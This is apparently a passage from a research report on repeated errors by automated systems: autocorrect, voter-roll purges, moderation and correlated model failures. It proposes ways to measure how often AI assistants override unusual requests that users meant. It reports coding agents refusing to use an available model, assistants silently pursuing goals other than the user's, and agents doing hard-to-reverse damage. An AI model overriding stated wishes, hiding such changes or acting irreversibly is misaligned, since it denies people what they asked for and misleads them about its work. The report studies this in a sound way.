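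In the "I Am Not a Typo" campaign's count, 41% of names were flagged, but the proportion of babies affected was probably much lower, because dictionaries are better at common names. According to Cambrian News, Microsoft's dictionary flagged only seven of the 100 most common Welsh girls' names and six of the top 100 boys' names. Still, some flagged names were not obscure. Parents in England and Wales named 430 girls Ottilie in 2021.

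The errors also varied with people's origins. The Irish Times' *Popular Irish names deemed typos by ‘harmful’ autocorrect filters* (2024) reports that the dictionary flagged 1,430 of the 3,367 names given to babies in Northern Ireland in 2022, and that many of the popular names it flagged were Irish.

When the campaign repeated its count for England and Wales a year after launching, the share of names flagged had risen slightly to 43%, according to BetaNews' *Don't let your child become a victim of autocorrect*. After Microsoft updated its software, the campaign found that only 2% were flagged, according to Creative Moment's *I Am Not A Typo campaign prompts Microsoft to update English (UK) dictionaries*. This suggests that repeated errors can be unusually easy to fix, because adding a name to the dictionary once prevents all future flags for everyone who has that name.

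The 2% figure is probably too low for names in general. The campaign's original list left out names given to fewer than three children in a year, and if the retest did the same, it excluded the names a dictionary is most likely to lack. The figure is also weak evidence about phones or other companies' software.

### Voters wrongly listed as having moved

In October 2017, the Electronic Registration Information Center, which compares records for its member states, gave Wisconsin a list of 341,855 registered voters who appeared to have moved. Wisconsin sent each person a postcard, and 6,153 replied that they were still eligible to vote at the same address. The state took the rest off the rolls, but restored 12,133 of them early in 2018 because it doubted the data. For that year's remaining elections, it put most of the others in separate poll books, so that anyone who hadn't moved could sign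 and vote.

Huber, Meredith and colleagues (2021) used this to find false flags in *The racial burden of voter list maintenance errors*. They collected the books from a sample of precincts and checked who had voted at the supposedly outdated address. About 4% of the people listed had done so. The share wrongly flagged is at least that high, since others may have stayed at their address and not voted. Among listed people who voted anywhere in Wisconsin, about 9% voted at the old address. That figure is probably too high for the whole list, because the researchers could trace votes at an old address more easily than votes at a new one.

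Based on estimates of each person's race, the minimum error rate was 2.7% for white people, 6.5% for minorities, and about 8% for Black people. Huber and colleagues had expected apartment addresses and large households, which make records harder to match, to explain some of the gap, but they did not. The researchers suspect that frequent moves are the cause, since it is harder to tell which of several addresses is the latest. Comparing people within the same municipality reduced the gap by about a third.

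These figures are shares of flags, and a person's chance of being falsely flagged also depends on how often people are flagged. A Guardian analysis of a later attempt to clean up the rolls, reposted in Fair Elections Center's *Rightwing group nearly forced Wisconsin to purge thousands of eligible voters*, found that voters in non-white and low-income areas were more likely to be flagged. Suppose one group gets 1.5 times as many flags per voter as another, and the share of its flags that are wrong is 2.4 times as large, the same ratio as between minorities and white people in the poll books. Its members are then about 3.6 times as likely to be falsely flagged.

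The study covers one list, so it can't show whether the same people are wrongly flagged repeatedly, but some of the causes would last. Wisconsin's election officials found that the list included people who had registered a car at a business address or holiday home. Unless those people change the registration, the next comparison could flag them again.

The postcards caught few of the errors because, as with the IRS letters, most of the people who needed to object never did. If everyone the state restored had really stayed at the same address, at least 27,000 of the flagged people had not moved, and fewer than a quarter of them replied.

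### Wrongful removals by group

Social media users also differ in how often they lose posts. Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021), in *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, asked 909 Americans whether a platform had taken down any of their content in the past year for reasons they disagreed with. Yes was the answer from 46% of transgender participants and 26% of cisgender participants, and from 34% of conservatives and 25% of political moderates. Black participants were more likely than white participants to have lost an account (16% compared with 10%).

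People can disagree with a removal that followed the rules, so the researchers asked 207 people from these three groups to describe what had happened. Of 66 transgender participants, 14 described content that a platform had removed as "adult" although it seemed to follow the guidelines, compared with two of 70 conservatives. One transgender participant had lost a Tumblr photo of themselves shirtless with their chest taped, which they said the site allowed. Fourteen of the conservatives described the removal of clearly false claims, as did two of the transgender participants.

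Haimson and colleagues couldn't see most of the removed posts, so they relied on these descriptions. They also note that all of them are politically liberal, which could have affected their judgements. More importantly for measuring concentration, the first survey recorded only whether a removal had happened, so someone who lost one post counts the same as someone who lost fifty. It also didn't account for how much people post. The group differences are therefore not per-person error rates.

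*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services on texts that people had already labelled as hateful or harmless. On one set of 7,800 texts, Google's service wrongly flagged 39% of the harmless ones. The set included 400 texts about Jewish people, half of them hateful and half harmless. Google's service flagged 385 of these, so it must have wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones, or 92.5%.

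Software wrote many of the texts in that set, and the tests date from 2024. The groups are defined by whom the texts mention, not by who wrote them. But people tend to write about their own lives, so someone who often posts about being Jewish would encounter this error far more often than the service's average suggests.

The services' error rates also varied widely. On the same 7,800 texts, Perspective, another service from Google's parent company, wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones but missed 75% of the hateful ones. Someone whose posts one service keeps blocking might have far fewer blocked on a site that uses another.

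### When every system fails the same people

Switching to another system helps only if it makes different errors. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with three companies that each wrongly reject two of the same ten good job candidates, an error rate of 20%. If no two companies reject the same person, everyone still gets at least two offers, but if all three reject the same pair, those two people get none.

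To find out which is more common, they looked at commercial services for recognising speech, facial expressions and the sentiment of written text. For each task, they compared how often three services were all wrong about the same item with the product of the three error rates, which is how often this would happen if the errors were unrelated. The table shows four of their eleven datasets.

| Dataset | Error rates of the three services | All wrong, if errors were unrelated | All wrong, observed |
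|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken commands (DIGIT) | 22%, 26%, 47% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Facial expressions (FER+) | 16%, 32%, 32% | 1.6% | 6.6% |
| Sentiment (YELP) | 4%, 11%, 49% | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| Sentiment (WAIMAI) | 11%, 15%, 18% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

Shared failures were more common than chance would predict in all eleven datasets. Some items are harder than others, and the services failed together more often on facial expressions that human labellers disagreed about. But they also failed together on some images that nearly all the labellers found clear. Toups and colleagues suspect that shared training data and methods explain some of the failures that difficulty doesn't. They couldn't test this because the companies disclose little about their systems.

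Improvements to a service did not reliably fix the items that the other services also got wrong. Amazon's sentiment service had a net gain of 303 correct answers on WAIMAI items from 2020 to 2021. None of that gain came from items that both other services got wrong, because Amazon's service fixed 78 of these and began getting 78 others wrong. Across all the improvements studied, such items made up 27% of the errors available to fix, but an average of only 10% of those fixed.

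A second opinion from a person may not be independent either. On 656 images of skin conditions, two dermatologists made the same errors even more often, relative to chance, than two computer models did. But unlike the doctors, the models had a problem with the darkest skin tones, where both were wrong on the same image 8.2 percentage points more often than they would be if their errors were unrelated. For the lightest skin tones, both were wrong slightly less often than that.

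Newer models can share errors as well. *EpiLens* (2026) used two of Google's Gemini models to label 122 research papers, running each model five times. When identifying the geographical area each paper covered, the stronger model made at least one error on 12 papers and the weaker one on 23. Both models made errors on 11 of the same papers, compared with about two if their errors had been unrelated. The models come from the same family, so this may overstate how often models from different companies share errors.

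These comparisons track recordings, images and texts, not people. Each "individual" in the work by Toups and colleagues is a single item, so the work can't show whether a system repeatedly fails on the same speaker. Voice recognition research has studied individual speakers for longer. In *Sheep, Goats, Lambs and Wolves*, Doddington, Liggett and colleagues (1998) analysed how much speakers differ in how easily software recognises them. They noted that researchers often acknowledged these differences but seldom studied them. In this field, "goats" are people who are hard for a system to recognise, so it tends to reject them even when they are who they say they are.

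Whether someone is a goat depends on the system as well as the person. *The Biometric Menagerie* (2012) describes twelve tests of iris recognition that used the same images but different settings, and who counted as a goat depended partly on the settings. Adjusting a system can therefore help some of the people it fails, but it can also create new goats, much as Amazon's update created new shared failures.

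### Whether the benefit to most people is enough

An operator might accept all this and still argue that correcting unusual inputs does more good than harm. Huber and colleagues make a similar argument about Wisconsin. They don't think their results should stop states from using the movers lists, because most of the people flagged had moved, and a method that never removed anyone wrongly would probably leave many ineligible registrations on the rolls.

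Suppose each of the 1,000 people in the example also makes five real mistakes, and the system fixes four of them. Suppose too that each fix counts as a gain of 1 and each false correction as a loss of 3.

| | Mistakes fixed | False corrections | Net effect per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 980 people | 3,920 | 196 | +3.4 |
| 20 people | 80 | 804 | −117 |
| Everyone | 4,000 | 1,000 | +1 |

The total is positive, so the system is better than no system if only the sum matters. The sum would be the same if everyone had one false correction, and each person would then gain 1. Someone who thinks small gains for many people can't justify a large loss for a few would accept that even spread of errors but reject one that concentrates them on a few people.

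But even someone who cares only about the total should want to change the system, because switching it off for the 20 would raise the total gain from 1,000 to 3,332. Correcting for everyone produces a better total than correcting for no one, and correcting selectively produces a better total still, provided that the operator can find the people who are losing out.

In typing, that should often be possible. Software could, for example, stop correcting anyone who has undone three corrections. Participants in Alharbi and colleagues' study repaired 64% of wrong autocorrections. If people undo false corrections at that rate, the 20 would each reach three after about 12 legitimate inputs on average. Only about one of the other 980 would have three or more false corrections in 100 inputs. Some people would also reach the limit by undoing good corrections, so it would be better for the software to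 stop changing only the word that someone keeps restoring and go on fixing other typos.

Learning from personal history can do this more gradually, and it improved accuracy for 42 of the 45 people in Fowler and colleagues' test. A table of replacements shared by all customers, like Alexa's, can't adapt to one person. Learning from personal history is riskier in fraud detection, where a thief could try to build a record of false alarms to earn an exemption. It also can't help much with decisions people face only once every few years, such as a check of the voter rolls.

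Making everyone's error rate equal would be the wrong goal. Deciding every case by coin toss would meet the requirement set by Kearns and colleagues, because everyone would have an error rate of 50%, so they look for the most accurate system that meets it. The goal for the 1,000 people should be to lower the error rate of the worst-off 20, because raising the rate of the other 980 would help nobody.

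The calculation above also assumes that a person's fortieth false correction is as bad as their first. It could be less bad, since people get used to an annoyance or find ways around it, but in many cases it is probably worse. One wrongly removed post is a nuisance, but someone who loses post after post may lose an audience or an income. Rashmi Dyal-Chand, a law professor who has written about autocorrect and names, says autocorrect is "not convenient and helpful" for people with names like hers, according to Creative Moment's *'I Am Not A Typo' calls for tech giants to correct autocorrect*. Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which disabled people responded to wrongful removals of their posts by censoring themselves or withdrawing from platforms. None of this measures how the harm grows with each additional error.

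The average error rate also becomes misleading when people stop using the system. If 10 of the 20 worst-off people left, the remaining 990 would have 598 false corrections in 99,000 legitimate inputs. The error rate would fall from 1% to 0.6%, although the system had not improved for anyone. To notice this, an operator would have to compare the past error rates of people who left with those of people who stayed.

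## How the rate could be measured for AI assistants

No AI company appears to have published how often its assistant overrides an unusual request that the person meant. The nearest large study is about friction, meaning anything in a conversation that slows someone's progress towards their goal. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found friction in 49.7% of 249,834 conversations from April and May 2026 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. In 42.0% of the conversations with friction, the user's request was underspecified and the model misread it. Because of how the conversations were labelled, neither figure measures how often the model overrode a request that the person meant.

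### What existing logs show

Anthropic ran its analysis tool, Clio, which has a language model answer preset questions about each conversation and then groups similar answers. Shao and colleagues saw only the totals for each group, not the conversations. The model first checked whether a conversation contained any friction. If it did, the model wrote a free-form description of the main cause and attributed it to the user, the AI or both. The prompt gave examples, such as the user making an ambiguous request or the AI misreading the user's intention.

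| Source of friction | Share of conversations with friction |
|---|---|
| User: underspecified request | 18.8% |
| User: adversarial intent | 0.6% |
| Model: limited capability | 28.5% |
| Model: hallucination | 8.3% |
| Model: other causes | 1.8% |
| Both: underspecified request, then a misreading | 42.0% |

Suppose someone asks for ten pieces of advice in one unbroken paragraph, and Claude returns a list. The labelling model could label this as a misreading or a limit of Claude's abilities. It might instead label the request unclear because it is odd, which would put the conversation in the largest category, along with requests for a "better" logo that didn't say what the user disliked. If the user accepted the list without comment, the model might record no friction. No question covered whether the request was unusual, whether the person meant it literally, or whether Claude replaced it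 with something more common.

The researchers also did little testing of the labels. For each question, they labelled ten conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and compared their answers with the model's. The answers matched 56% of the time at first, and the researchers reworded the prompts until they matched every time. They measured this final agreement on the same conversations that had guided the rewording. Even on new conversations, ten matches out of ten would be compatible with a true accuracy of about 70%.

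Anthropic could add a question to Clio about whether the assistant replaced an explicit request with a more usual one. This would take little effort and would give a first count, but it would miss replacements that aren't visible in the conversation and wouldn't show which of the original requests people had meant.

Logs from coding agents contain many more objections. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to share them. In sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code, developers interrupted the agent or pushed back on 50.2% of prompts, while the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. Pushback includes reports that the code doesn't work, so most of it may not be about the agent overriding what the developer wanted.

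The closest existing category is the "default-driven override", from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which covers cases where an agent followed its usual practice against the developer's stated preference. The researchers used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which something went wrong between a developer and an agent. The episodes came from 20,574 sessions, some of which were from an earlier release of SWE-chat. The model attributed 2.44% of the episodes, or about 390, to default-driven overrides. For example, agents refused to use gpt-oss:20b, a language model that was available, because their own knowledge was out of date, much like a phone that changes a name missing from its word list.

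The 2.44% is a share of recorded breakdowns, so it doesn't measure what fraction of unusual requests agents override. It is also uncertain as a share of breakdowns, because two experts who labelled the causes of 100 episodes agreed on only 65% of them, and the model matched their final answer on 72%. With errors that common, the estimate for such a small category could easily be several times too high or too low. The model attributed 36% of episodes to a plain failure to follow instructions, which may include many other overrides.

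These coding studies count only problems that developers mentioned. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used a language model to look for failures in 100,000 WildChat conversations. In 79% of the failures it found, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. That figure is high partly because 63% of the conversations contained only one user message, which left the user no later message in which to complain. Among longer conversations, the share was 50%. One of the most common types was the "silent mismatch", in which the assistant pursues a different goal from the user's but gives an answer plausible enough that nobody remarks on it.

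Even when people object, they often leave out what they wanted. In *LiveAsset*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 331 corrective or clarifying messages from SWE-chat and found that 135 pointed out a problem without stating a requirement for the result. *Feedback by Design* (2026) describes earlier work on chat logs in which most usable feedback came from short retries and terse follow-ups. A message such as "no, try again" is evidence of a failure, but it doesn't show whether the assistant overrode an unusual wish or misunderstood an ordinary one.

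### Deciding in advance what counts as unusual

A better measurement would start with a rule for which inputs are anomalous, and the operator should apply it before anyone sees what the assistant did. Otherwise, reviewers who know the assistant overrode a request may be quicker to call it unusual, and overridden requests would be overrepresented.

The rule could compare a request, read literally, with the most similar common request, and count it as anomalous if people in the same situation make the common one, for example, at least 100 times as often. By that rule, asking for an essay with no paragraph breaks would probably be anomalous, but asking for an essay about an obscure village would not, unless a famous town had nearly the same name. Measuring only how improbable the text is wouldn't work, because almost every long prompt has unique wording and would count as anomalous.

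A model other than the assistant should do the scoring. An assistant that has no information about gpt-oss:20b can't reliably estimate how often developers ask for it, and that gap causes the override. The operator should save the score with each input so that later analyses can try a stricter or looser threshold.

### Finding changes that the assistant didn't announce

An assistant sometimes announces a correction, for example by writing "I assumed you meant the 2025 figures". It can also answer a different question without comment, or do most of what the person asked but ignore one condition. A count of announced corrections would fall if the assistant mentioned fewer of them, even if it overrode just as many requests.

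A second model could find silent changes by splitting each request into separate requirements and checking each one against the result. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents, already includes a prompt that lists the result the user asked for, one clause per line, along with what changed in the code and what the agent said. This information would often be enough to detect that an agent had ignored a clause without mentioning it.

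The checker would have to separate overrides from failed attempts, such as producing four typos when the user asked for three. It would also make mistakes. In the study by Tang and colleagues, a second pass rejected 46% of the episodes the first had extracted. In about four in ten of those, the model had applied its own standards to fault the agent, though the developer had shown no dissatisfaction.

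People therefore need to read a random sample of the responses in which the checker found no override. Suppose the checker finds 10,000 overrides among 100,000 unusual inputs, and people who read 1,000 of the other 90,000 responses find 20 more. The checker has missed about 1,800 overrides in total.

### Establishing what people meant

The operator would next draw random samples from both the unusual inputs that the assistant overrode and those that it followed. Both groups are needed to estimate the base rate of legitimacy, which is the share of all unusual inputs that people meant. Sampling only the overridden inputs would give the legitimate share of corrections, which is the share of overridden inputs that people meant.

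Another model that rereads the conversation can't settle what the user meant. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) argues in its title that user feedback contains information that models can't detect. There are three ways to get this information from the user.

- **Asking before acting.** The assistant shows the literal reading and the more common one and asks which the person meant. The person's memory is fresh and no result has influenced them, but the question interrupts their work.
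- **Asking afterwards.** Within a few hours, the operator shows the person their request and the specific change, and asks what they had wanted when they wrote it. This doesn't alter how the assistant handled the request, but some people will have forgotten or won't reply.
- **Using a behavioural signal.** The operator looks for a pattern that suggests an override, such as someone repeating their original wording within two messages. This costs users nothing, but the operator must first check the pattern against people's answers, as researchers did for the retract-and-reorder measure in hospitals.

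Testing a behavioural signal has to include people who didn't show the pattern as well as people who did. If 80% of people who repeated their wording said the assistant had overridden something they meant, the signal would be fairly precise. It could still miss most false corrections if people usually give up or fix the result themselves instead of repeating their wording.

Measuring the rate also requires clear rules for what counts. The rules in *SWE-WhatIf* distinguish a correction of the agent's work from a next step, an answer to the agent's question, or information the agent could not have had, and they warn against judging by tone alone. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which infers developers' satisfaction from their next prompt, has annotators choose "Cannot Judge" if they can't decide within about three minutes. Without such an option, guesses would be recorded as observations.

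Praise is also an unreliable signal. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that many of the prompts that led to positive feedback in one public collection of chats were attempts to get around a model's safety rules, in which users praised the model to encourage it.

### Estimating the errors that nobody undid

Suppose an assistant corrects 10,000 unusual inputs and people undo 400 of the corrections. The reversal rate is 4% of all corrections. The operator then asks 500 people, chosen at random from the other 9,600 cases, and 60 of them say that the correction was wrong and they had meant what they wrote. That is 12% of the sample, which implies about 1,152 false corrections among the 9,600. Adding the 400 gives

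(400 + 0.12 × 9,600) / 10,000 = 15.5%.

The legitimate share of corrections is therefore almost four times the reversal rate. Because the sample has only 500 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12.8% to 18.3%.

This calculation assumes that all 400 undone corrections were false, that everyone in the sample replied, and that their answers were accurate. The table shows how the estimate changes if one of these assumptions fails.

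| What really happened | Legitimate share of corrections |
|---|---|
| All the assumptions hold | 15.5% |
| A quarter of the people who undid a correction had changed their minds | 14.5% |
| 3% of people whose correction was right said it was wrong | 12.9% |
| 10% of people whose correction was wrong said it was right | 16.8% |
| The operator asked 1,000 people and only 500 replied | 9.8% to 57.8% |

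Missing replies matter far more than the other problems, as with the unanswered IRS letters. The last row shows the range of possible results, with one end calculated as if none of the corrections were false among people who didn't reply, and the other as if all of them were. To narrow that range, the operator has to follow up with some of these people, for example by offering a random subset of them a payment to reply.

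In this example, people undid 400 of about 1,550 false corrections, or 26%. If that fraction stays stable, the operator can estimate the number of false corrections from undo records alone for a while, and repeat the survey whenever the product changes.

Suppose 95% of people in the sample of inputs that the assistant followed say they meant what they wrote. Then about 85,500 of the followed inputs and 1,550 of the corrected ones were intended, out of 100,000 unusual inputs, so the base rate of legitimacy is 87%. The assistant overrode about 1.8% of the unusual inputs that people meant. If the checker missed some silent changes, the 1.8% would be too low, but the base rate would still hold, since it depends only on what people meant.

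### How many answers it takes

For a simple random sample, the number of answers needed to estimate a rate *p* to within a margin *e*, with 95% confidence, is

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *e*².

If the rate is about 30% and the margin of error is 3 percentage points, the operator would need about 900 answers. If 30% of people reply, the operator would have to ask about 3,000, and the bias from missing replies would remain.

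The formula assumes that each answer is independent. If the operator instead takes ten inputs from each person, and errors tend to fall on the same people, the tenth answer from someone adds less information than the first. The required number grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ,

where *m* is the number of inputs per person and ρ is the correlation between errors within a person. With ten inputs each and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, and the operator needs about 3,300 answers from 330 people.

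Nobody appears to have measured this correlation for AI assistants, though Tang and colleagues provide a rough guide. They found that if one session in a software project contained a breakdown, the next session in the same project had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% otherwise. The difference corresponds to a correlation of about 0.18, which would reduce the requirement to about 2,400 answers. But their figure covers all breakdowns in neighbouring sessions, and errors caused by a lasting fact about a person could be more strongly correlated.

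Taking one input from each of 900 people is the most efficient way to estimate the average, but it can't show whether anyone experiences the same error repeatedly. Even a sample of 330 people with ten inputs each would include only six or seven people from the worst-affected 2%.

### People with only a few inputs

A raw error rate means little for someone who has made only one or two unusual requests. *Partial pooling* deals with this by combining each person's record with the average for everyone, and giving the person's own record more weight as it grows. If the assistant has falsely corrected *x* of someone's *n* intended inputs, and the average rate is *a*, the pooled estimate is

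(*x* + *k* × *a*) / (*n* + *k*).

The average gets as much weight as *k* of the person's own inputs. In a standard version of the model, *k* equals (1 − ρ) / ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so the average gets less weight when people differ more. The table uses a correlation of 0.3, which makes *k* about 2.3, and an average error rate of 5%.

| False corrections | Raw rate | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
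| 0 of 4 | 0% | 2% |
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 34% |
| 2 of 4 | 50% | 33% |
| 20 of 40 | 50% | 48% |

Someone with 20 false corrections in 40 inputs almost certainly has a lasting problem, and the estimate barely changes, whereas someone whose only input was falsely corrected may just have been unlucky.

Pooling initially judges a new user by the average user, much as a spelling corrector judges a rare surname by how often the average person types it. The user's first estimate will therefore be near the average even if every unusual request they make will fail. That estimate is acceptable for deciding which accounts to examine first, but not for dismissing someone's complaint. Pooled estimates also vary less than people's true rates, so an operator who counts the estimates above 40% will find too few badly affected people. The fitted model gives a better count because it estimates how widely the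 true rates vary.

### Randomising the response

Surveys show how often corrections were wrong, but not whether people would have been better off with a different response. Where the stakes are low, the operator can find out by randomly choosing whether the assistant corrects the input, follows it as written, or asks a question. Suitable cases might include the format of an answer or the first draft of a poem. The assistant would also need to be unsure what the person meant, because overriding a clear request for an experiment would be hard to justify.

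Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational User-AI Intervention*, took WildChat messages that had led to a disappointing answer, had a model rewrite them, and generated new answers. When GPT-4o both rewrote the messages and answered them, a GPT-4o judge preferred the new answer 80% of the time. But the original answers came from older models, so some of the gain came from the newer model rather than the rewriting. When a small Llama model rewrote the messages, the new answers won 36% of the time if the same model wrote them and 59% if GPT-4o did. The researchers had no access to the original users, so they could not test whether those users preferred the new answers. They call live A/B testing the ideal way to find out whether rewriting helps.

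The main outcome of a live test should be whether people say they got what they wanted. If 70% say so when the assistant follows the literal request, the test would need about 1,250 people per group, or 3,750 across three groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 75% in another group. Each person should stay in the same group throughout, because the test can't measure the effect of repeated corrections on someone whose requests are corrected one time and followed literally the next.

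Randomisation also provides a check on the survey. Since people are assigned to the three groups at random, the share who meant their literal words should be about the same in each. If 60% of the people whose requests the assistant followed say they meant their literal words, but only 45% of those it corrected do, then either the assistant's response influenced their answers or different kinds of people replied in each group.

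### Leading questions and changed minds

Asking "Did we get this wrong?" encourages people to complain, while asking "Did you mean the 2025 figures?" encourages them to agree with the correction. A more neutral question would show both readings of the input in random order, with options for "neither" and "I don't remember". If people tend to choose the reading shown first, the operator can measure that bias and remove much of it by averaging over the two orders.

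Users also often decide what they want only after seeing a result, as Liu and colleagues note. Someone who asked for an essay without paragraph breaks may prefer the version with them, and may then say that this is what they wanted all along. In *SWE-chat*, a model classified the user as a "mind changer", someone who redirects the goal partway through, in 4.6% of sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code and 8.0% of other sessions. Asking users before the assistant acts avoids this problem, so the operator can check later answers against a small sample collected that way.

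### People who leave

Some of the people with the worst experience will stop using the assistant before anyone can ask them about it. Shao and colleagues counted restarts only when someone began again within the same conversation, so they left out people who quit the chat. In a randomised test, the operator can at least compare how many people in each group come back. If 20% of the people whose requests the assistant corrected never return, compared with 17% of those whose requests it followed, corrections drove away about three in every hundred people.

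Simulated users can't yet fill this gap. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models playing a user tend to keep cooperating until the task is done. The researchers gave models 735 real conversations in which the user had eventually disengaged, and asked after each turn whether the user would now leave. The best model identified the right turn in only 10.7% of the conversations.

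### Agents that act before anyone can object

An agent may send an email or delete a file before the person knows that it changed the request. Only 11 of the breakdowns that Tang and colleagues found did damage that was hard to reverse, but five of those affected systems outside the project. Such cases may become more common as people give agents longer tasks and watch them less closely. One in a thousand Claude Code turns in Baumann and colleagues' data lasted at least 55 minutes, long enough for an agent to build a lot of work on an early misreading.

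The operator could have the agent record what it is about to do, then pause before the irreversible step in a random sample of unusual requests and ask the person to confirm. If the agent was about to send a message to a different address from the one the person typed, the operator would learn from the answer whether this was a false correction, and nobody would receive the wrong email. Randomly overriding requests of this kind would be wrong. The pauses would add some time, but only in the sampled cases.

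For long tasks, the question should describe the specific change. A developer who approves a finished program may not know that the agent ignored one of their instructions an hour earlier.

### Protecting unusual people

Finding repeated errors requires linking each person's inputs over time. Unusual inputs are often the most revealing, since they may contain a rare surname, an uncommon illness or a phrase from a small dialect. Storing them with notes on whether each was intended would pose a serious risk to the people the research is supposed to help.

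Clio avoids much of this risk by releasing only totals for groups of conversations, but those totals can't show whether the same person had one false correction or twenty. A compromise would be to keep the text where it is and ask any follow-up question in the original conversation. The system would then report only three numbers for each person: how many unusual inputs they made, how many the assistant overrode, and how many of those overrides they said were wrong.

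Even counts can expose someone if very few people share them, so privacy rules often hide small groups. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, a rule that hid any group smaller than 50 would remove the 20 people who had about 80% of the errors. The problem is smaller for a large service, where 2% of a million users is 20,000 people. It returns when the operator wants separate results for a small language community or people with a particular disability. The operator may then also have to ask people about traits they would rather not disclose.

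The operator could instead recruit volunteers who agree to closer tracking, but volunteers may not be typical. Baumann and colleagues caution that the developers who shared their sessions were early adopters. The operator could check for a difference by comparing how often volunteers and other users undo corrections, which it can count without reading anyone's text. If volunteers undo 8% of corrections and everyone else undoes 4%, the volunteers' error rate probably doesn't apply to other users without adjustment.
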